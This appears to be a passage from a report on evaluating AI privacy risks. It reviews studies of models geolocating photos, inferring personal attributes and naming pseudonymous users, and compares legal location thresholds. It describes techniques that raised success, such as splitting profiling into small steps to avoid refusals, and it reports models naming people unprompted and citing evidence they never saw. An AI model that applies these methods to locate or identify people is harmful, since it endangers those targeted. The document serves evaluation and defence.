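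The model's accuracy depended heavily on how the testers put the question. When they simply asked GPT-5-mini for the location, it placed 7.6 per cent of the photographs within 1 km, and web search raised this to 11.1 per cent. GeoTrace, using the same model, more than doubled the 7.6 per cent figure. A developer who tests only the plain question could conclude that a model is below a threshold when a modestly determined user could get it to exceed that threshold.

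The same paper tests a defence called GeoShift, which edits a photograph before its owner posts it. It picks a false location with similar climate, vegetation and buildings, then changes a few small details to match. In one example, it moved a sailing ship from San Diego to Sydney by changing the ship's name, the lettering and the flag. When Gemini planned the edits, the share of photographs that Gemini placed within 1 km fell from 25.7 to 3.8 per cent, and its median error rose from 9 to 1,156 km. When a smaller open-weight model planned them, the share fell only to 9.3 per cent.

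Planting consistent false clues about location protected people much better than hiding the real ones. Removing or painting over the revealing details cut the share of photographs that GPT-5-mini located within 1 km from 17.0 to 10.9 per cent, while GeoShift, which plants false clues, cut it to 2.5 per cent.

In 35 per cent of GeoShift's failures, the scene had a distinctive feature that small edits could not disguise. In the other 65 per cent, the attacking model detected contradictions between the clues and rejected the false ones. When an attacker asked Gemini for three candidate locations instead of one, at least one was within 1 km of the true location for 9.0 per cent of the edited photographs.

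GeoShift would also be weaker for people who post often. If it makes each picture of the same balcony look as though it was taken in a different city, a viewer can compare the pictures and discard the edits. Shi and colleagues suggest using one false location for all of them, but have not tested this. The defence also does nothing for photographs that are already online, and it requires people to post untrue pictures. If the edits point to a real street, they could lead a stalker to someone else's home.

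### Homes, selfies and refusals

For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs with iPhones in six parts of California to create a test called DoxBench. It includes photographs of homes, staged selfies, and reflections in cars and windows, which are modelled on the attack on the singer in Tokyo. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 564 m of the true location, a distance taken from California privacy law.

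Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 19.7 per cent of the photographs that closely, and GPT-5 placed 17.4 per cent. A group of 268 people with little experience of the task, who could search the internet, placed 6.0 per cent. Scores were lower where privacy mattered most. The models' average share of correct answers was 11 percentage points lower for homes with nobody in the picture than for recognisable people in public places, and another 3 points lower for recognisable people at home. For reflections, the average was only 3.5 per cent.

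GPT-4o often declined to answer, so its score reflected its willingness to answer as well as its ability. It gave a usable address for just 13 per cent of the photographs and placed 6 per cent of the full set within 564 m, the same share as the inexperienced humans. About 47 per cent of the addresses it gave were therefore within that distance. When Luo and colleagues told it to reason through the clues first, it answered 74 per cent of the photographs it had previously declined, and placed nearly 12 per cent of that group within 564 m.

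Luo and colleagues tried to combine the answer rate and the size of the errors in a single score, measured in bits. GPT-4.1 is slightly ahead of GPT-5 on that score, although GPT-5 placed more photographs within 564 m. Someone setting a threshold would learn more from seeing the answer rate and the share within 564 m separately.

### Champions and holiday photographs

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, Georgia Institute of Technology, 2026) compared models with three expert GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, Radu Casapu, using 500 scenes from the game. Casapu named the right country 97.3 per cent of the time, and the other two experts did so 96.7 and 90.0 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 91.2 per cent.

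This result is compatible with Anthropic's finding that its best models beat champions, because the two tests measured different things. Talreja and colleagues tested older models and gave no credit for getting close within a country. The experts also had some help that the models lacked, including an occasional look at the game's compass, and could use tricks specific to the game, such as recognising the Street View car. Casapu told Georgia Tech (2026) that perhaps only a handful of players can still beat some of the top models. The country score has little bearing on privacy harm, because a stalker needs more than the name of a country to find someone.

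Talreja and colleagues' more useful finding is that even the best models, when they named the right country, sometimes cited road signs or writing that did not appear in the picture, or claimed to have checked Google Maps when they had no tools. James Hays, one of the researchers, believes the models recognise the place first and look for evidence afterwards. This casts doubt on attempts to use models' explanations to learn which details give people away. Shi and colleagues, for instance, report that signs featured in 69 per cent of the explanations for photographs placed within 1 km. Their editing experiment is stronger evidence that signs matter, because changing the signs and other details changed the answers.

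Newer models do not always locate photographs more accurately. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a 2025 test in which the investigative group Bellingcat gave 24 models 20 of its staff's holiday photographs and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode did best. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model. The older model identified a city street with skyscrapers behind it, while GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country for the same photograph.

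GPT-5 scored higher than o4-mini on DoxBench, 17.4 per cent to 12.1 per cent, the reverse of Bellingcat's result. Luo and colleagues ran both models at medium reasoning effort through OpenAI's developer interface, whereas Bellingcat used the consumer product and a high-effort version of o4-mini. Bellingcat's twenty photographs are also too few to settle the question, because one or two surprising answers can noticeably change the average. Still, Bellingcat tested what an ordinary subscriber would get, and a developer can't assume that each release will outperform the last in the consumer product.

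### Why the figures disagree

| Test | Photographs | Best model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6,000 from Flickr | Claude Mythos Preview | 23.7% within 1 km |
| Shi and colleagues | 525 ordinary outdoor scenes | Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% within 1 km |
| Luo and colleagues | 500 from California | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.7% within 564 m |
| Grainge and colleagues | Similar to social media posts | GPT-4.1 | 61% within 1 km |
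| Grainge and colleagues | 500 worldwide street views | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% within 100 km |
| Talreja and colleagues | 500 GeoGuessr scenes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% in the right country |

Accuracy varies most with the type of image. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of photographs. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate by distance on all four. It placed 61 per cent of the images resembling social media posts within 1 km, compared with 19 and 23 per cent of the images in two Flickr sets. About 85 per cent of the social-media-like images contained text, such as a shop name, which makes them much easier to locate. Every model's score on that set is a whole percentage, which suggests that the researchers used only 100 images. If so, the margin of error on the 61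 per cent is about 10 points either way.

Results can differ even between two sets of street views. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sampled Street View scenes within 10 km of cities, and GPT-4o's median error was 216 km. In Grainge and colleagues' broader sample, which included rural areas, the same model placed only 6 per cent of scenes within 100 km of their true locations.

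Accuracy also varies by region. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (2025) reports that Gemini-1.5-Pro's average error was 399 km for cities in developed countries and 806 km for those in developing countries. A worldwide average can therefore understate the danger to someone in a well-photographed city. Testing only one region can overstate the danger, because a model can score well by favouring that region in its guesses. In the Korean test *AI Knows Where You Are*, some small models were more accurate than larger ones at the 20 km threshold because they guessed Seoul too often.

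Web search has not consistently helped models locate photographs. When Shi and colleagues added it to the plain question, more answers fell within 1 km of the true location but slightly fewer within 25 km. *Where on Earth?* (2025) found that neither search nor longer reasoning reliably helps when a picture contains few clues. When Jay and colleagues gave GPT-4o the results of a reverse image search, its median error rose from 197 to 368 km, apparently because irrelevant matches misled it. Letting models look around the scene worked much better, cutting the mean error by up to 31 per cent.

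The choice of human baseline can change the conclusion even more than the choice of tools. Inexperienced people had a median error of 37 km on DoxBench and 3,737 km in Jay and colleagues' test. The DoxBench group saw only images from California and could search the internet, while the other group was eight volunteers who saw scenes from 88 countries. A threshold defined as "better than humans" is therefore too vague.

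Overlap with training data can inflate scores as well. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) reports that photographs in the standard Flickr tests were often taken close to places in the usual training sets. In OpenStreetView-5M, a large street-view collection, only 0.1 per cent of test locations are within 1 km of a training location. A system can therefore do well on the Flickr tests partly by copying the coordinates of a similar training picture, which rarely works on OpenStreetView-5M.

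Systems may also recognise the photographer. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in four of five standard tests, 56 to 98 per cent of the test images came from photographers who also appeared in the training or search data. They then split OpenStreetView-5M so that no photographer appeared in both the test images and the training or search data, and retrained or rebuilt three specialised location systems. The systems' accuracy at naming the country fell by 27 to 39 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images barely reduced it. Two general-purpose models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, rose to the top of the ranking, so earlier rankings had understated the danger of general-purpose models relative to specialised ones.

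The separation could not remove images the general-purpose models had already seen in training, so memory may still raise their scores. The best check is to test models on new photographs. Anthropic repeated its test with pictures newer than its models' training data and got a similar spread of results. *AI Knows Where You Are* also tested models on new photographs, taken in Seoul for the study. Some models were less accurate on these at 1 km, Gemini most of all, but most were more accurate at 100 m and 20 km, perhaps because the new pictures were sharper and had clearer text. Memory probably explains part of the models' scores on old public photographs, but not enough to dismiss their ability to locate photographs.

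### What a test for private harm needs

None of these tests measures how often a model could find a stranger's home from the pictures that person has posted. DoxBench comes closest, but it covers only one state. A test of this would need many residential scenes, scored separately from other places, because a model can earn a good average by locating shopfronts and town centres. Volunteers could provide recent photographs of their own streets and the views from their windows, as eight members of Shi and colleagues' research group did.

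It would also need sequences of dated photographs from the same person. As in the earlier calculation for 20 photographs, the number of people a given score exposes depends heavily on whether their pictures show many different places or the same few. Anthropic scored each photograph separately, so Mythos Preview's 23.7 per cent doesn't show which is more common. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) goes a little further by having a model combine its analyses of three images from one social media post. A fuller test would follow each volunteer over several months and report the share of people whose home the model found and how many different places it identified correctly. The tester should supply the dates, since in the trial described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, models were worse at dating pictures than at locating them.

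Attackers often know something already, as the stranger knows that the nurse lives in Melbourne. A realistic test would include such a hint and measure how much closer the model gets to the true location than the hint does. Zhang and Wang told five models that a photograph was taken near a named place, which was between 0.5 and 6 km away. When the photograph contained few clues to its location, the models' typical error equalled the distance to the named place, which means that they had just repeated the hint. When the clues were clearer, the typical error was between 24 and 69 per cent of that distance.

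Finally, the tester should record how confident the model is in each answer. Suppose two models each place 250 of 1,000 photographs within 1 km. The first marks 200 answers as certain, and 180 of those are right. The second marks 800 as certain, and 240 of those are right. A stalker who acts only on the certain answers would be right 90 per cent of the time with the first model and 30 per cent with the second.

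The evidence so far suggests that models judge their own answers poorly at fine resolution. *TimeSpot* (2026) found every model it tested overconfident, with a wider gap between confidence and accuracy for countries than for continents. Zhang and Wang asked models whether a photograph came from within 150 m of a claimed place. When the models wrongly said yes, they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 84 per cent of cases. They might have been surer still when they were right, so this result alone doesn't prove that their confidence is useless. A tester can find out by measuring and publishing the precision at each level of confidence, at 1 km or less, for homes alone.

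## Testing what models infer from writing and whom they can name

Two years of posts can reveal much more about the nurse than a photograph does, including her age, job and income, and perhaps her name. Researchers use attribute tests to measure how well models infer such facts, and re-identification tests to measure how well they find the name. In the attribute tests below, the best models are usually right more than 80 per cent of the time. In the re-identification tests, models correctly name between 3 and 67 per cent of people, and much of that spread seems to come from how easy the subjects were to find.

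### The 520 Reddit profiles

Many current attribute tests follow a design that Staab and colleagues introduced in 2023. They took 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments, mostly from forums where people were likely to mention personal details. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and recording what they could tell about eight attributes, and they rated their certainty in each label. They could see forum names, such as r/Houston, and search the web in the hardest cases, while the models received only the comments.

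GPT-4, the best of nine models, matched 85.5 per cent of the 1,066 labels that the researchers were reasonably sure of, and 95.2 per cent when allowed three guesses. Staab and colleagues estimate that models did the work 240 times as fast as human readers and at a hundredth of the cost.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4 correct, one guess |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
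| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The researchers scored GPT-4 only on attributes that a human reader had already inferred, so these percentages are not the share of people whose attributes it exposed. For income, they had 40 usable labels for 520 people, and GPT-4 got 25 of them right, which confirms that it inferred the income of about 5 per cent of the group. It may have been right about others, but the researchers had no usable labels for them. The labels are also the researchers' own judgements, so if a joke misled both the researchers and the model, the model's answer counted as correct.

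Staab and colleagues never released the profiles because they are too sensitive. *SPARC* (2026) describes this as a central difficulty for the field. A common substitute is SynthPAI, a public collection of about 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. These people's attributes are known exactly, but their comments may contain the kinds of clue that language models easily produce and recognise.

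In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested three methods, all using GPT-4o, on synthetic and real writing. The method from the 2023 study was right 88.7 per cent of the time on 269 synthetic users from SynthPAI. It was right 92.1 per cent of the time on 208 real Reddit users who had stated their age or sex in their profile tags, though this test covered only those two attributes. Synthetic text therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the scores badly, at least for easy attributes.

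Khan and colleagues' own method was slightly less accurate, but it records which posts each conclusion came from. For the real users, it typically cited about 3 per cent of a person's posts. Given only those posts, GPT-4o still inferred the attribute correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent when given the same number of random posts. Someone who knew which few posts to delete could therefore protect herself considerably.

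### What counts as correct

Testers differ in how exact an answer has to be. Khan and colleagues accept an age range that contains the true age, and a location that is correct but less specific than the label. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, a model that guesses Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain for someone in Qatar fails if only its first guess counts but passes if all three do. When an attribute has only two or three possible values, three guesses are almost certain to include the right one.

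That study also has a second model score the answers, giving 1 point for a precise answer, 0.5 for a less precise one and 0 for a wrong one. An average of 0.5 could mean half the answers were precise and half were wrong, or that every answer was right but less precise. These outcomes would expose people very differently, so a tester should report accuracy separately at each level of precision.

### Rare and sensitive attributes

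None of the eight attributes in the 2023 test is an illness, a religion or a sexual orientation. Average accuracy on common attributes is almost no guide to how well a model infers these. Sex and location supplied nearly half of the labels, so they largely determined GPT-4's average. If the researchers had added 20 labels for a rare illness and GPT-4 had got all 20 wrong, its average would have fallen only from 85.5 to 83.9 per cent.

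A test for a rare attribute also needs many people who don't have it, so the tester can count false alarms. The Reddit test couldn't measure how often a model would attribute an illness to a healthy person.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether sensitive attributes can be inferred from messages that an AI assistant writes for its user, rather than from the user's own posts. It covers ten attributes, including diabetes, pregnancy, religion and financial distress. The assistant has notes about an invented person, three of which point to one sensitive attribute, and it answers a routine request, such as one about a hotel booking. A second model plays the recipient and guesses the attribute from the exchange. If the assistant asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, the recipient may infer diabetes even though the message never mentions it.

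When Huang and colleagues told GPT-6.1-Sol to protect the user's privacy, it never stated the attribute outright. The recipient still inferred it in 21 per cent of cases with one guess and 25 per cent with three. The one-guess figures for Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash were 15 and 13 per cent. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute, so a single reply would usually reveal less.

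Huang and colleagues also ran each case without the three sensitive notes and subtracted how often the recipient named the attribute anyway. This removes the credit a recipient would get for always guessing a common condition. Attribute tests on people's own posts could use the same correction. But the results still don't show how often a guess of diabetes would be right among real customers.

### Building a profile from a name

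Chen and colleagues tested what a stranger could learn about a person after identifying them. Their system started with a full name and an employer or university, searched the web repeatedly, and combined what it found. The first subjects were 30 consenting computer scientists, and the researchers checked every fact by hand.

The study's best-known result is over 90 per cent factual accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3. GPT-4o reached 92 per cent in about five minutes but refused to profile 30 per cent of the subjects. The $3 cost is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 93 per cent but took about 21 minutes. Human experts took 18 minutes per person and made no mistakes, but they found only 15 facts to Gemini's 96.

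"Accuracy" here means precision, the share of a model's stated facts that were correct, so about seven of the 96 facts Gemini gave about each person were wrong. Accuracy also varied by subject. In one category, Gemini was right 98 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 only 21 per cent.

Computer scientists leave an unusually large public record, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds. GPT-4.1 found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92 per cent of them. Much of this profiling is lookup, but some requires inference. From one volunteer's location-tagged posts about cafés and restaurants, the system inferred a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and the volunteer's approximate wealth.

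### From posts to a name

In the cycling forum example, the search starts without a name. Lermen and colleagues tested this situation on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised what each user had posted and removed names, account handles and links. An AI agent then used the summary to search the web for the person.

The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67 per cent. It abstained in 86 cases and gave 25 wrong names, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, which works out to about $1.50 to $6 per correct name when failed attempts are included.

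The same researchers built a second system for someone who knows a person's name and wants to find that person's pseudonymous account. They used it to search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the ones that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each profile and converted the summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Another model chose the most likely match from the 100 nearest accounts, and a stronger model judged how confident to be in that match.

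With the confidence cut-off set for 99 per cent precision, recall was 45.1 per cent. An older method, adapted from the attack on Netflix ratings, reached 0.1 per cent. Searching by embedding alone reached 4.4 per cent, so most of the improvement came from having models reason about the shortlist.

The older method was a weak baseline for this task because it was designed for film ratings and had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no facts, such as whether they had mentioned a particular city or programming language. A skilled investigator would have been a more demanding comparison, but testing one on 987 people would have cost far more.

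People who post more are easier to match. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90 per cent precision, recall was 3.1 per cent for people whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1 per cent for those with ten or more.

### 822 synthetic interviews

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created a set of interviews to measure how much web search contributes and how well defences work. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives, and had linked to web pages about themselves. For each person, a model collected facts from those pages and wrote an interview in which the person talks about using AI at work. The researchers redacted names and other direct identifiers. Thirty people who tried to tell a sample of these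 interviews from real ones did no better than chance.

Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. The best five identified 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of the interviewees, taking 41 to 258 seconds on average. Two of the five used the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, so restricting the leading proprietary models would not have prevented a determined attacker from doing this equally well.

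Three open-weight models still identified between 15 and 28 per cent of interviewees without web search, so they were drawing on what they had learned in training. Memory also helped when search was on, since in nearly half of its correct identifications Kimi K3 searched for the right name before that name had appeared in any result. The test therefore measures inference, lookup and memorisation together, and it overstates the danger to people who don't appear in the training data.

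Finding a relevant page was the main obstacle. Once the right name appeared in a search result, models identified the person 91 per cent of the time, but even the best configuration's searches returned the name for only 53 per cent of the interviews.

### Film ratings, search histories and prompts

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated two famous re-identifications with AI agents. In the first, an agent received a few of a Netflix user's film ratings, with some stars and dates altered, and had to find that user among 1,000. The paper compares the agents, which needed only plain instructions, with an older method that experts had designed for this purpose. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time, Claude 4.5 53.3 per cent, and the older method 56.0 per cent, or 60.2 per cent with a looser date tolerance. With eight ratings, all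 of them succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time.

The second test used search histories that AOL released in 2006. An agent with web access named 10 people from 40 histories, and the researchers corroborated each identification with public records. They had chosen those 40 histories for their repeated mentions of the same places, jobs or unusual interests, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of AOL users could be named.

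Ko and colleagues also found that models sometimes name people without being asked. When they gave Claude 4.5 an ordinary analytical task involving an anonymous set of records and a named one, it linked the anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An employer who asks a model to summarise an anonymous staff survey might therefore receive a name they didn't ask for.

Some services pass people's prompts to an AI developer without their names or internet addresses. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether the developer could still recognise returning customers. They compared the embeddings of anonymous conversations with those of earlier ones from known accounts. When set to falsely match at most 10 per cent of strangers, this method recognised at least one conversation from 50 to 75 per cent of users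 of coding tools, and from up to 10 per cent of users of a general chatbot.

The coding group had only about 30 known users, and people who return to the same project are probably easy to match. The chatbot result is too weak to justify accusing anyone. If there are as many strangers as known customers, a system that recognises 10 per cent of customers and wrongly matches 10 per cent of strangers makes at least as many false matches as true ones.

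### Recognising a writer's style

AI models can identify some writers by their style, even when the content reveals little. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named the journalist Kelsey Piper as the most likely author after she pasted in 125 words of an unpublished column. The model also named her from a school progress report and a college application essay. According to Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), Claude needed 1,441 words of an old piece to identify the columnist Megan McArdle, but only 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), a blogger who claims to be very little known online reports that Claude identified them too.

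These are anecdotes from people who publish under their own names, and nobody has counted the writers Claude failed to recognise. Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little, and Claude couldn't name them. The nurse has published nothing under her own name, so her style would probably not identify her either.

But some of the failures came close. Claude attributed one friend's messages to Piper and to another member of the same online chat group. A wrong answer like that could still lead someone to the right social circle, which may contain a few dozen candidates.

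### When a model knows that it doesn't know

Wen and Li asked the models to rate their confidence in each name. A model could offer several names for one interview, and for six of the configurations, only 18 to 45 per cent of all the names were right. Among the names that these configurations rated as high or very high confidence, 89 to 97 per cent were right. Kimi K3 gave a name with at least high confidence for 39 per cent of the interviews.

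An attacker can act on such names without checking most of them. At 30 per cent precision, he has to check more than three names for each correct one, compared with just over one at 95 per cent. If each check takes an hour, the confidence labels save him over two hours per victim, which is worth far more than the few dollars he pays for the model.

Average accuracy can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose one system gives a name for only 5 per cent of 100,000 accounts and is right 95 per cent of the time. It names 4,750 people correctly and 250 wrongly, so its average accuracy across all the accounts is below 5 per cent. Another system gives a name for every account and is right 10 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy is more than twice as high, but it produces 90,000 wrong names along with 10,000 correct ones. The first system is more dangerous to the account holders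 if the attacker has to be right before he acts, while the second is more dangerous to everyone else because it names so many of the wrong people.

A tester should therefore report recall at a fixed high precision, as Lermen and colleagues do. In their LinkedIn test, raising precision from 90 to 99 per cent lowered recall only from 54.2 to 45.1 per cent. An attacker could cut the share of wrong names from one in ten to one in a hundred and still find most of the same people.

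This reliability is less certain outside the test. Lermen and colleagues accept that their subjects were unusually easy to find and that recall would be lower for ordinary accounts. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about ordinary people.

Wen and Li's results suggest that only some models become less confident when they have less evidence. When they turned off web search, which left the models with much less evidence, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash became less confident, and the precision of their confident answers stayed above 93 per cent. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became more confident, marking 60 per cent of its names as high confidence or better, up from 15 per cent, while the precision of its "very high" answers fell from 99 to 55 per cent. Models are similarly short of evidence about people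 with little public information, so a tester should include such people, and some who can't be found at all, before relying on a model's confidence.

Evaluators also have to separate abstentions from refusals. In a test on real interviews with 33 scientists, Lermen and colleagues counted 22 "refusals or abstentions" together. A model that abstains may be unable to name the person, while one that refuses may do so if asked differently. In the profiling study, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70 per cent of direct requests made without web search and every request made through its research agent. When Chen and colleagues' system divided the work into small steps, it refused only 3 per cent.

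### Masking, false details and privacy instructions

The usual way to anonymise text is to mask names, places, organisations and dates. Staab and colleagues found that this lowered GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location from 86 to 55 per cent. Masking worked best when people had stated their attributes outright and much less well when a reader had to infer them.

Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 of their interviews. They chose interviews in which at least one configuration had already identified the person, which is why the figures without a defence are so high.

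| Defence | Average of 12 configurations | Kimi K3 | GPT-4.1 Mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% | 42.0% |
| Masking names and similar details | 62.0% | 85.3% | 26.6% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.0% | 18.9% |
| Removing passages that a trained model flags | 35.1% | 54.5% | 11.2% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% | 15.4% |
| Telling the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% | 7.0% | 38.5% |

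After masking, at least one configuration still named the person in 85.3 per cent of the interviews. A job, a project and a span of years can identify someone even if the text contains no names. Adding false details worked better than masking, as it did for photographs, but several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details can also endanger other people. When a model's search results included the right name but it gave a different answer, it named another specific person 82 per cent of the time.

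Privacy instructions reduced the average most, but their effect ranged from almost stopping Kimi K3 to hardly affecting GPT-4.1 Mini. When models withheld the name, it had still appeared in their search results in 37 per cent of cases, and the answer still described the person in detail in 58 per cent. One answer left out a research fellow's name but gave the field and two institutions, enough for a reader to find the person. In Ko and colleagues' test, a similar instruction reduced linking but also made the models worse at the user's task.

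Chen and colleagues tried a privacy instruction too, and it blocked almost nothing. The results probably differ because Wen and Li openly asked the models to identify the interviewee, while Chen and colleagues' system prompted them to score a search result or extract facts from a page, which looks like ordinary office work. Such instructions also don't protect people from an attacker who can remove them, as anyone running an open-weight model can.

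*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that writers can apply themselves. The method rewrites the most revealing words in a post, then adds a short string that makes a model decline to answer. On open-weight models, it cut the accuracy of attribute inference from about 50 per cent to below 5 per cent. Finding the right string requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so only the rewriting works against closed models. An attacker who noticed the string could also delete it, and the clues remaining in the text would be as useful as before.

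Pham and colleagues tested whether rewriting prompts would keep their system from identifying who wrote them. One tool changed writing style and another removed identifying details, but neither meaningfully reduced the share of users the system recognised.

### Whose writing the tests used

The share of people named falls sharply as the subjects become less public.

| Test | How the researchers chose the people | Named |
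|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News | Had linked to their own LinkedIn pages | 226 of 338 (67%) |
| Wen and Li, synthetic interviews | Had introduced themselves online and linked to pages about themselves | 47–48% of 822 |
| Lermen and colleagues, real interviews | Scientists who discussed their past research | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Ko and colleagues, search histories | Histories rich in places, jobs and interests | 10 of 40 (25%) |
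| Wen and Li, real interviews | Everyone in the collection | 43 of 1,250 (3.4%) |

Both sets of real interviews come from a collection that Anthropic published after removing some identifying details. Nobody outside the company has a list of the interviewees, so the researchers could count only the matches they could verify by hand. Some of the 43 matches may be wrong, and the models may also have made correct matches that nobody could confirm. Even so, 3.4 per cent is probably a better guide than 67 per cent to how often models can name people who were not selected for being easy to find.

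The synthetic interviews also favor the attacker. A model wrote each one from web pages about a real person, so there were nearly always pages to find. Someone who has only posted under a pseudonym may have no web pages about them.

The nurse falls between these groups. She has written far more than an interviewee, which makes her easier to identify, but her name may appear online only on a staff page and in a list of race results. None of these tests measured how often a model can name people like her. Researchers could measure this by recruiting volunteers who post under pseudonyms and agree to tell the tester, but not the model, who they are. In a study by Chen and colleagues, 30 volunteers let a system profile them and then checked the results, which suggests that enough people would agree.

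## Numerical limits already used in law and official practice

A developer who needs a numerical threshold could borrow one from regulators. Regulators have set distances within which a location needs special protection, minimum populations for areas named in medical records, and maximum acceptable risks of re-identification. They wrote these limits for data that an organisation already holds, so limits that suit a hospital or data broker may not suit an AI model.

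### Distances that make a location "precise"

Several American privacy laws give extra protection to "precise geolocation", where "precise" refers to how closely the data locates someone. The definition in California's main privacy act, quoted by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, covers data "derived from a device" that places someone within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 m). The state's *Civil Code section 1798.99.90*, which concerns reproductive health clinics, uses the same radius. Other states chose 1,750 feet (533 m), according to *Precise geolocation*, a note by the law firm BCLP. The Californian definitions give no reason for the distance.

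These laws are largely a response to the trade in phone data. In *Location Information and the Threat to Civil Rights*, Snow (2026) told California's privacy agency that data brokers hold mobile device records on 500 million people and sell access to billions of location points a day.

The US Justice Department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) restricts deals that would give China, Russia and other "countries of concern" access to Americans' sensitive data. The rule treats a location as precise if it is accurate to within 1,000 m. Two commenters asked for a smaller radius, in line with state laws. Officials replied that they had looked at the accuracy settings that Android and iOS offer to app developers, which are 10, 100, 1,000, 3,000 and more than 10,000 m. They judged that locations coarser than 100 m could still endanger national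 security, so they chose the next setting, 1,000 m.

The Department also cites guidance from an advertising trade group, but that guidance would treat a location known only to within 1,000 m as imprecise. It lets companies make a location imprecise by recording only that a device was somewhere in an area of 800,000 m² (the Department prints "meters", but only square metres make sense). A circle of that area has a radius of about 505 m.

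The federal rule also limits how many people a deal can cover. *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (eCFR, 2025) applies to location data on more than 1,000 US devices, counted over 12 months. The threshold is 100 people for genomes, 10,000 for health or financial records, and 100,000 for identifiers such as names linked to account numbers. The thresholds still apply if names are removed, because the Department believes a hostile government could still identify people from large anonymised datasets.

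### How many people a circle holds

A legal radius, like the 1 km circle discussed earlier, covers far more people in a city than in the countryside. Manhattan has roughly 27,000 residents per km², while Wyoming averages about 2.3.

| Legal radius | Area | People, Manhattan | People, Wyoming average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,750 feet (533 m) | 0.89 km² | 24,000 | 2 |
| 1,850 feet (564 m) | 1.00 km² | 27,000 | 2 |
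| 1,000 m | 3.14 km² | 85,000 | 7 |

At the same population density, the largest legal radius covers about 3.5 times as many people as the smallest, whereas a circle in Manhattan covers more than 10,000 times as many as one of the same size in Wyoming. A location known only to within 5 km is not "precise" under any of these laws, yet at Wyoming's average density about 180 people live within that distance, far fewer than in the area of a "precise" location in Manhattan. Most people in Wyoming live in towns and have many more neighbours than the average suggests, but someone on a remote ranch may have none within the circle.

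A fixed distance makes more sense if the aim is to hide which places someone visits. The protection then depends on how many clinics or churches are in the circle, rather than how many homes. But this number also varies by area. A small town may have only one clinic, and a location a few kilometres off would still identify it.

### Minimum populations

The US health-privacy rule issued under HIPAA sets a minimum number of people instead of a distance. A hospital can share records freely once it has removed certain identifiers, including names, full dates and most geographic details. The text, reproduced in OHSU's *Patient identifiers from HIPAA Administrative Simplification* (2018), allows the hospital to keep the first three digits of a postcode only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Otherwise, the hospital must replace them with 000.

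The regulation gives no reason for the 20,000 figure. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* describes the method as a whole as a way to give hospitals a simple, definitive procedure that requires little judgement. The alternative is to have an expert determine that the data is safe to release, according to d3rx's *HIPAA De-Identification Standard (45 CFR 164.514(a)-(b))*.

A population minimum requires a larger area where people live farther apart. A circle with 20,000 residents has a radius of about 490 m in Manhattan and 53 km at Wyoming's average density. The minimum also protects fairly well against someone who knows only common facts, such as sex and year of birth, because on the earlier assumption about ages, an area of 20,000 people has about 125 of each sex born in any given year.

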